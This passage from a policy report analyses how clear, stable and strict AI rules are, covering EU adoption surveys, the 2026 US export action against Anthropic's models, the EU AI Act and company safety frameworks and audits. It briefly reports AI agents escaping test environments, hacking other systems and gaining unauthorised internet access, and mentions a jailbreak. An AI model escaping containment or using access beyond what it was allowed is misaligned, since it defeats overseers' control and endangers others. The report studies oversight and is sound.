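This can be reconciled with Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen's view that uncertainty hurts small firms most, because a firm has to take AI seriously before it worries about the law. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes research in which smaller firms were more likely to see AI as irrelevant to their business. Few firms with that view would reach Eurostat's question about legal consequences. The small firms in the American experiment reacted strongly when told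 about the law, which suggests that legal doubts could become more common among small European firms as their interest in AI grows.

National figures show the same link between complaints and interest. Among medium-sized firms, those in Denmark were the most likely to cite a lack of expertise (15.4%), and Denmark also had the EU's highest rate of AI use, at 42%. Romania had the lowest, at 5.2%. The EU's AI Act and the GDPR apply in both countries. It is hard to believe that any differences in national enforcement explain an eightfold gap, so something other than EU rules must account for most of it.

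### Use rose while the doubts remained

The share of EU firms using AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Over the same year, the share of undecided or reluctant firms that had legal doubts barely changed, from 52.5% to 53.6%. AI use can therefore grow quickly without any general improvement in legal clarity. It grew faster still in Finland, by 17 percentage points in the year to spring 2026, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). The theory of waiting would predict such rapid growth for a product that firms can try cheaply and cancel.

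AI use might have grown faster without legal doubts, so the figures don't prove that those doubts are harmless. Some of the EU's rise also comes from a change in method. The AI Council at BCCI points out that Eurostat counted eight AI technologies in 2025 instead of seven.

A steady share of complaints doesn't mean that individual firms' doubts stayed the same, because the figures cover only firms that have considered AI but don't use it. Suppose there are 100 such firms and 50 have legal doubts. If 20 of the firms without doubts start using AI, 50 of the remaining 80 have doubts, and the share rises from 50% to 63% although no firm has changed its mind. If the law became clearer and the reassured firms adopted AI, they too would drop out of the figures, and the share with doubts might not fall. Eurostat would have to follow the same firms from year to year to find out whether their doubts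 had changed.

The EU published the final text of the AI Act in July 2024, but that doesn't seem to have reassured many firms by the 2025 survey. Perhaps they were worried about other laws, or hadn't learned how little the Act requires of an ordinary user. AI Council at BCCI quotes European Commission guidance from November 2025 on companies whose staff use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text. The Act required such a company to make sure its staff knew about risks such as invented answers. The Act's fines of up to 3% of turnover didn't cover this duty. A clearer explanation would mostly show such a firm that the law is lenient, and could encourage adoption without any change in the rules. For a firm that wants to use AI to screen job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk, an equally clear explanation would describe much heavier duties, though the EU has postponed them.

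### How much the wording of a survey matters

How important legal doubts appear depends on a survey's respondents and subject. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports an EU survey of small, medium-sized and some slightly larger companies, in which 49% cited legal uncertainty as a barrier, about as many as cited cost (50%) or lack of expertise (48%). But the survey covered AI together with "algorithmic management", meaning software that helps to assign work, judge performance or plan staffing. Mistakes there can lead to claims from employees, so legal worries are likely to be more common than for translation software.

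An OECD survey of smaller firms came closer to measuring clarity alone. In it, 26% of firms said they could not understand the digital regulations they were supposed to follow, while half named a shortage of skills as their main barrier, according to The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up*. In most of these surveys, lack of expertise ranks first and legal uncertainty is a common secondary complaint. Some of the missing expertise may be legal, however, since a firm with a good compliance officer would have fewer doubts about the same law.

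Europe and America report similar rates of AI use, but this doesn't show that Europe's stricter rules are harmless. The US Census Bureau's figure of 17% to 20% is close to the EU's 20%, but it includes firms with fewer than ten employees, which tend to use AI less and which Eurostat leaves out.

### Measuring the effect of AI laws

The AI Act's causal effect on firms' use of AI will be hard to estimate. The Act applies from the same dates in every member state, so researchers can't compare EU countries with and without it. Firms in Norway or Switzerland might serve as a comparison, but many of them sell into the EU and may follow its rules anyway.

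American state laws look more promising, because a state with an AI law often borders one without. But difference-in-differences would be less reliable here, because many chains will probably choose one AI system for their shops in both states, and firms hear about a law long before it applies. For example, Colorado postponed its AI law, which gave firms time to prepare and to hope for a weaker one.

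Comparing different uses of AI within the same firms might work better. The EU's high-risk duties will cover recruitment software but not most translation software. If firms slow their use of recruitment software but not translation software as the duties approach, strictness is a likely reason, though researchers would still have to allow for the possibility that translation software is improving faster. They could then check whether firms' use of recruitment software changes when regulators publish detailed guidance on it without changing the duties. That would come much closer to testing the effect of clarity.

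## Rules for frontier AI

Firms can use only the models that developers release, so rules for developers also affect adoption. A handful of companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In the United States, written federal rules for these companies are very light, but in June 2026 the government held back the newest models of two of them.

### A voluntary scheme and a sudden withdrawal

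President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for powerful models. Under the scheme, a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that this part does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing".

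The scheme was lenient on paper but never very clear. It covers models above a certain level of hacking ability, which officials measure with a classified test. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that developers can ask the government whether an unreleased model qualifies. There is no published threshold they can check themselves. Keeping the test secret may be justified, because a developer could otherwise train a model to look harmless on it, but that doesn't justify hiding the deadlines or the grounds for a decision.

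Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It barred all foreign nationals from access, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone to comply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, which Anthropic considered minor. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier American use of export controls of this kind.

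Fable came back online on 1 July. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release. It also agreed to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request gave it only to a small group of partners. The wider launch had to wait for what Axios called a "green light" on 8 July.

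Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article. Conner makes the full argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. No single step amounted to licensing, but after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI could hardly treat a request as optional. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reaches the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The White House disagrees, and an official told CNBC that it does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

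Conner's description seems right about June and July, when two leading developers each held back a model until the government was satisfied. Developers can't tell from two cases in a month whether every later release needs permission, so the system is unclear as well as stricter than the text of the order.

### Rules that only large companies have read

The White House finished the framework for the voluntary scheme on 1 August and showed it to selected companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those at the White House meeting where companies agreed to it. Smaller and open-source developers generally weren't part of these talks, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). More than 25 organisations from left and right have asked for the framework to be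 published. In early November the government still refused to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information).

The same rules can therefore be fairly clear to OpenAI and opaque to a start-up. This is worse for small firms than ordinary vagueness, where every firm has only the same text to interpret. It also gives the companies involved in the discussions little reason to press for publication.

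### What developers would gain from a predictable review

A clear review might still cost developers more than the system they complain about. Suppose the government suspends one release in four for 19 days, the length of Fable's absence. On average, each release loses

0.25 × 19 = about 5 days of sales.

Even a well-explained compulsory 30-day review would cause a 30-day delay each time, unless the company could use those days to finish other preparations. By this measure, the company should prefer the unpredictable system unless it expects suspensions to last more than 120 days on average (30 / 0.25).

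The suspension could have lasted longer, because Anthropic had no assurance in June about when the ban would end. By the bad news principle, a legal limit on how long a suspension can last could be worth more to a developer than a full account of what triggers one. Bove also mentions that investors may hesitate to buy Anthropic's shares if the government can switch off its models at will.

Customers have less to lose. A business that had built a service on Fable lost access to the model overnight, but it could still use Anthropic's other models or those of its rivals. The sensible response is to make it possible to switch suppliers, which costs money but doesn't require giving up AI.

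In June 2026 some people in the industry wanted a return to "Biden-style regulation", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). The article also quotes Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, who complained of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" of approvals. Conner points out that President Biden's 2023 order had only two main kinds of regulation for AI and cloud companies, both small compared with the new system. The old rules were thus lighter in practice as well as easier to predict, so people in the industry could want them back, and agree with Khan, without preferring clarity to leniency.

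### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those that the White House published in December. By 31 December each company must form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

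The accord's promises remain voluntary. The companies will hire auditors a month before the standards are due, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord is clear in the narrow sense that a company can easily tell whether it has hired an auditor, but nobody outside the companies yet knows what would count as failing an audit.

The accord adds little regulatory certainty. The companies made all five commitments on Stan's list, and none restricts what the government may do to a model. A company could meet all five and still receive a letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

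### State laws and the bills that would replace them

California and New York have clearer rules. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state, in most cases within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting. These duties are modest for companies of this size. A developer can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, so the overlap adds little work, though it could add much more if two states required different tests.

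State rules for frontier AI may not last. Trump's December 2025 order called for a federal law to override state AI laws, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). It also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws, Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen note. By August 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee planned to take up frontier AI legislation within weeks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*.

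OpenAI has proposed writing the main state laws into federal law and then barring the states from adding their own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls this "reverse federalism". The plan would come close to making the rules more certain without changing how strict they are, although it would also strengthen the federal centre that evaluates frontier models. It is one of the few proposals that follow the case for clear and stable rules literally.

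Politico published a confidential draft of Anthropic's own bill on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

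In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The leaked bill would provide such a process but set a very high bar for blocking a model. If Anthropic described the June evidence accurately, the government would almost certainly have lost in court under that standard. The bill therefore offers developers both clarity and leniency. Safety advocates noticed the leniency and called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

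Conner also wants Congress to write clear rules, but ones that give the government more power. In the article for the Center for American Progress, Conner suggests letting the president temporarily restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to reverse the decision. Conner and Anthropic agree that a statute should replace unexplained letters. They disagree about how dangerous a model must be before the government can act, and clearer rules won't settle that disagreement.

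### Europe's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and developers can estimate a model's total before training starts. This threshold is a crude measure of danger, but it is much clearer than a classified American test. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

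Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate frontier AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026). A company with yearly revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

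Some of the duties remain vague. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the Act defines a "serious incident" for AI systems but not for the models inside them. Calfee and Craswell would expect over-compliance when duties are vague and fines are large, so developers might report trivial events to be safe. The extra reports would take them little effort but could make the important ones harder to find.

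In 2025 the EU also published a code of practice that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Clearer wording would address the uncertainty, but the EU would have to cut provisions to address the second complaint.

A larger doubt is whether the Act applies before a model goes on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as early as December, Reuters (December 2026) reported, citing Bloomberg. But the Act exempts research, and some lawyers think this puts such testing outside the Commission's authority, according to The Next Web (October 2026) in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*.

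Either answer would make the law clearer, but one would make it more lenient and the other stricter. If the exemption covers the tests, a developer can run risky experiments in its own laboratory without EU oversight. If it does not, the Act covers much more research than many developers had assumed, as plant breeders found with EU law on GMOs after the 2018 ruling.

### Whether postponement is leniency

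The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. These duties fall mainly on the makers and users of particular products, so they affect adoption more directly than the duties on frontier models do. Most of the high-risk duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules were due a year later. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most of the duties and 2 August 2028 for AI built into such products.

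Postponement is clearly lenient for a firm that has not prepared. If compliance costs €120,000 a year, a 16-month delay saves that firm €160,000. A firm that prepared on time saves much less, because it has already paid to set up its systems. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the duties were due, so any firm that waited for certainty before preparing would have been far too late if the amendment had failed.

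The delay also weakens the new dates. Suppose a firm can prepare now for €200,000, or wait until autumn 2027 and pay €50,000 extra for rushed work. If there is some chance *p* that politicians will drop the duties first, waiting saves money on average when

*p* × 200,000 > (1 − *p*) × 50,000,

or when *p* is more than 20%. A firm that had thought the first deadline immovable might well put the chance above that now.

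Postponement both relaxes the rules and adds uncertainty, but these effects influence different decisions. A shop can use recruitment software this year with fewer duties and cancel it if the rules become too costly, which should raise adoption in the short run. A company that spends three years developing such software cares more about the law in 2028, and the extra 16 months may matter less to it than a reliable date.

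The delay could add clarity if the EU uses it to finish the technical standards that turn the duties into specific tests. The Commission originally proposed to start the duties once those standards were ready, with the two dates as the latest start. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but they mean the duties will start even if the standards aren't ready.

### Britain's choice to wait

Britain has no law specifically for frontier models. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and independent checks. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business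 Quarter, December 2026) reports that Burnham indicated such principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September.

This is close to the case for leaving rules open. Britain's market is small next to those of the United States and the EU, so a British rule that conflicted with theirs might just delay releases in Britain. But international principles are usually too general for a developer to work out which tests to run. Burnham's speech also suggests that a future law could be demanding, so firms know that today's rules are light but not what will replace them.

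British officials can still learn while they wait, because Anthropic let the UK AI Security Institute help test Fable's safeguards before launch. Conner asks in Lawfare whether the secret American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain could lose much of the benefit of waiting.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Clarity | Stability | Strictness |
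|---|---|---|---|
| US federal review | Low, especially for small firms | Low | Light on paper, sometimes severe in practice |
| White House accord | Clear dates, unwritten standards | Low | Low |
| California and New York laws | Fairly high | Low while Congress may override them | Moderate |
| EU duties for frontier models | Clear threshold, vaguer duties | Fairly high | High |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | Moderate | Lower after the postponement | Low until December 2027, then high |
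| Britain | High for now, since no frontier law exists | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgments. The rating of EU stability, for instance, depends on whether the postponement makes firms doubt the rest of the Act. Still, none of the six is clear, stable and strict at once. Supporters of certainty say firms can tolerate that combination, so their claim has not yet been tested in frontier AI. The opposite view has not been properly tested either, because no large market combines light duties with a believable promise to keep them light.

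### What AI sandboxes offer

Some governments hope to avoid these problems with regulatory sandboxes, which the EU's AI Act requires member states to provide. A participant gets advice from officials and a final report that it can use as evidence of compliance. If it follows the officials' guidance in good faith, it faces no fines for breaking the Act during the test, though anyone it harms can still sue. These sandboxes mostly provide clarity, with a little leniency.

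A bill that US Senator Ted Cruz introduced in 2025 would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total. Ten years is long enough to matter to an investor, unlike the six months of relief in the British fintech sandbox. The bill would also leave each company dependent on an individual decision, much as drone operators depend on waivers.

Sandboxes suit a hospital start-up better than a frontier developer. A start-up can learn a lot from a few hundred patients, while a company that has spent billions on a model needs millions of customers, and some dangers may appear only when that many people try to misuse it. The limited preview of GPT-5.6 resembled a sandbox, since a few chosen partners used the model first. But there was no published test that OpenAI could pass to end the preview, and other developers learned little about what would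 satisfy officials.

Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen recommend using sandboxes to test rules and gather evidence for later laws, but not to replace stable legislation. Precedents from the British fintech sandbox suggest that officials should also publish their decisions.

### The investment boom

Investment in AI grew rapidly while these rules were unsettled. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training and running large models, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, double the figure a year earlier. About 93% came from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). If regulatory uncertainty makes firms wait, Nvidia's data-centre customers should have been among the first to do so, since their investments are expensive and hard to reverse.

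High expected returns don't explain this by themselves. Take a data centre that costs 100 and will be worth 200 under a mild rule or 60 under a strict one, with even odds. Building now gains 30 on average. Waiting a year for the rule gains

0.5 × (200 − 100) / 1.1 = 45.5,

so the firm should wait even though its expected return is 30%. Now suppose that rivals would take customers in the meantime, and that a data centre built a year late would be worth 40 less. Waiting then gains only 27.3, and the firm builds now. The head start has to be worth more than 34 to change the decision. In a race between a few large companies, that is easy to believe.

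The firms may also stand to lose little from the rules. If the government bans a new model, its owner can run older models on the same chips or rent the chips to someone else. Suppose the strict rule would leave the data centre worth 110 instead of 60. The firm could not lose money by building, so it would have no reason to wait for an announcement, even if it had no rivals.

The boom is therefore strong evidence against the claim that uncertainty is the main obstacle to AI investment, at least among the companies that buy most of the chips. It is consistent with the theory of waiting, which predicts that companies will invest despite uncertainty when they would lose a lot by delaying or could tolerate the worst case. Spending might still have grown faster under settled rules. Nvidia sells around the world, so there is no obvious unaffected group to compare it with.

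Supporters of lighter rules can't cite the boom in chip sales as proof either. Many buyers probably expected American rules to stay light, but sales kept growing after the government showed in June how severe it could be. Customers had ordered some of those chips long before June, so the 2027 figures will be more informative. Chip sales also measure investment rather than adoption, because a company can buy processors before it knows whether ordinary firms will pay for the services that run on them.

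### Slowing development without slowing adoption

This report has so far treated faster adoption as better. Some rules for frontier AI, however, aim to slow the development of more capable models, because their developers may not be able to control them or prevent their misuse. Development and adoption are separate, so a government could want hospitals and shops to adopt existing models as quickly as possible but want the next generation to arrive later.

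The June export controls came closer to doing the reverse. They immediately took a finished product away from Anthropic's customers, while Anthropic could still work on its successor, though shutting out its foreign staff may have slowed that work. A review before release has the same weakness. During those 30 days the public can't use the model, but the developer's engineers may be using it to build a better one. If the EU's research exemption is as broad as some lawyers think, European law also has its main effect at release. To slow development itself, a rule would have to cover training or the developer's internal use of its models.

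Clarity can help such a rule work. In the data centre example, the firm builds immediately because it fears losing customers to rivals. If every rival has to wait too, that loss disappears and waiting is again worth 45.5, compared with 30 for building. A company will hold back more willingly if it knows exactly what the limit is and that its competitors must obey it. Voluntary pauses are hard to sustain because a company's rivals haven't promised to pause too.

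An unclear threat of restriction may speed up the release of frontier models. A developer that expects a limit but doesn't know where it will fall has a reason to train and release its next model before the limit is set, just as ride-hailing companies launched before regulators had decided. A hospital, meanwhile, can buy AI with more confidence if a clear limit applies only to models far more capable than the one it uses.

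However, a precise limit is easier to avoid. If the rule applies above a certain amount of computing power, developers will try to get better results while staying just below it, as they could with the EU's threshold. A limit that binds only American companies also leaves them worried about Chinese ones. And officials may not know where to set the limit. According to a Carnegie Endowment proposal (2025), the chief task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to reduce disagreement about how large the risks are and when they will arise. The proposal is to regulate large developers as organisations, rather than particular models or uses. Such rules could set clear disclosure requirements long before anyone can say what to forbid.

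The fall in venture deals after the GDPR counted as a harm because the law was not meant to reduce investment. But if a government deliberately limits the training of larger models, spending on the largest data centres should fall. A study that reports only that fall would show whether the rule worked but leave open whether it was a mistake. Researchers would need separate figures for how many firms use AI and how quickly the most capable models improve.

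## AI companies' own safety frameworks

A safety framework is an AI company's own published rules for when it will train, use, release or hold back a model. Like a law, it can be clear or vague, and strict or lenient. But a company can change its framework quickly and without anyone else's consent, so instability is a bigger problem for frameworks than for most laws.

### Who relies on a framework

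Customers need to predict whether the model they use will stay available and when they can buy the next one. How the company does its research matters much less to them.

Investors need to predict how much revenue a company will give up for safety. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the largest initial public offering on record. Eleven days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model. The shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Some investors may have thought the delay made another forced withdrawal like the one in June less likely. But one morning's price is weak evidence of this, especially since Nolan also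 mentions rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

Regulators need to know what a company does with a model before releasing it. They also use safety frameworks to check compliance, since California requires the largest developers to publish one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. It mainly covers models already released, and OpenAI expects to update it as its processes and the law change.

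Companies need to know whether a competitor will really hold back. In the earlier data centre example, a firm was willing to wait only if its rivals had to wait too.

### Anthropic's waits and holds

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes voluntary steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time". One is a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model for capabilities research (work to make later models more capable). The wait is meant to slow the process in which AI models help build their successors. The rule is clear and mild, and it doesn't delay customers because it restricts only Anthropic's own researchers. It isn't very stable, though, since Anthropic calls it an experiment.

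Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", the filters that detect and block harmful use (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause has no end date, and Anthropic itself will decide when the filters are good enough. For a customer who wants the next model, the pause is stricter than the 14-day wait and much harder to plan around.

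Suppose a software company has engineers ready to build a service on that model. Keeping them free costs $50,000 a month, while moving them to another project and replacing them later costs $150,000. If the hold will last two months, the company should keep them free, for $100,000. If it will last six, the company should move them. If both are equally likely and nobody will say which, the cheapest choice is to move them now for $150,000. Knowing the date would reduce the average cost to

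0.5 × 100,000 + 0.5 × 150,000 = $125,000.

An announced date is therefore worth $25,000 to this company, even if it doesn't shorten the hold. The company could also limit its losses by building on a rival's model.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next frontier Claude model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Customers can still use the current models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

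The press didn't always distinguish between these measures. Johnson describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release. A customer who read only that article might expect the release hold to end in January, although Anthropic has not set an end date.

How strict the delay is depends on the measure. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. But Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that the 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up while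 AI was taking over the research. Because the wait applies again with each new model, it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Both estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty.

Anthropic's main framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, also has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Cotra (2026) describes its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in capabilities that is twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI's work on the research, and not just extra computing power, explains the acceleration.

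In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Including expectations gives an earlier warning, but outsiders then have to judge a forecast as well as a measurement.

### OpenAI's reviews and pauses

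OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches the "High" level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice.

On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might have reached the higher level, Critical, for cybersecurity. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, the company concluded that it had. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had launched the model by 11 September. Crossing the highest threshold therefore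 led to stronger safeguards but did not keep Astra off the market for long. Customers couldn't have predicted the launch date from the threshold, because the date depended on when OpenAI considered the risks "sufficiently minimized".

In November OpenAI described a staged process in *Managing frontier AI risk*, in which a model needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks. In September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it had called them an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify them. The order of the stages is clear, but not how long each takes or how much evidence is enough. Some details are very exact, such as OpenAI's ability to stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order,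 though this figure doesn't show an outsider what would lead OpenAI to give the order.

OpenAI paused training in response to incidents. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused some of its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its isolated test environment. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The second pause was strict but short, and nobody outside OpenAI could have planned for it.

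| Commitment | Clarity | Strictness | Who feels it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | High | Low | Its researchers |
| Anthropic's release hold | Low, with no end date | High while it lasts | Customers |
| Anthropic's training delay | Clear minimum, no maximum | Moderate | Its researchers |
| OpenAI's staged review and safety cases | Clear order, unclear tests | Potentially high | Its researchers, then customers |
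| OpenAI's September pause | Low in advance | High but short | Its researchers |

Of these measures, only the release hold directly keeps a finished model from customers, so it is the most likely to slow adoption in the short run.

### What outsiders could check

The most thorough outside check so far concerned Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews, studied internal data on computing power and AI use, and took no payment.

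METR had access to both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version added that the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models it considered was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

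Readers of METR's work can check much less. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic did this to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss. The public therefore learned the conclusion and roughly how much of the argument was missing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress should demand the full report.

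This was still better than earlier arrangements. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Several companies took part in METR's pilot earlier in the year and had no right to approve the joint publication, but METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

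Acceleration would also be hard to measure even with better access. METR's main estimate was a factor of about two, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Estimates from the benchmark scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the scores were analysed. Careful people with the same data could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, even though the threshold is a precise number.

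### Precise thresholds or judgment

AI companies face the same choice between rules and standards that Kaplow described for governments, but each company both writes its own requirements and judges whether it has complied. This makes precision more valuable, because a company can easily reinterpret a vague promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

A precise commitment is easier to check than a vague one. Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture what it calls "employee-like access". Their evaluators could check a 14-day wait by comparing the date a model was ready with the date researchers began to use it. Checking whether OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" a risk requires expertise and a long argument. The training delay is also hard to check from outside. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round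 of pretraining and would have moved on to the next stage anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

Precision also makes a commitment easier for other companies to copy. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A recruit can explain a fixed waiting period in one sentence, but it would be harder to persuade a rival to copy Anthropic's judgment.

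However, a precise number may depend on a vague condition. If the 14-day wait applies only to new frontier models, someone must decide what counts as one. If a small update doesn't count, a company could make many small updates and never have to wait.

Thresholds also go out of date. In August OpenAI called its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons between its previous risk report and its August 2026 report. Supporters of judgment can fairly question the value of thresholds if companies must rewrite them every few months.

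Customers and rivals would have little reason to trust a safety threshold that a company may move just as its models approach it. A company can best address this by setting the date of the next revision in advance and obeying the old threshold until then. An outdated threshold can still be useful if it errs on the side of caution, though it could also hold back a model that everyone now considers safe.

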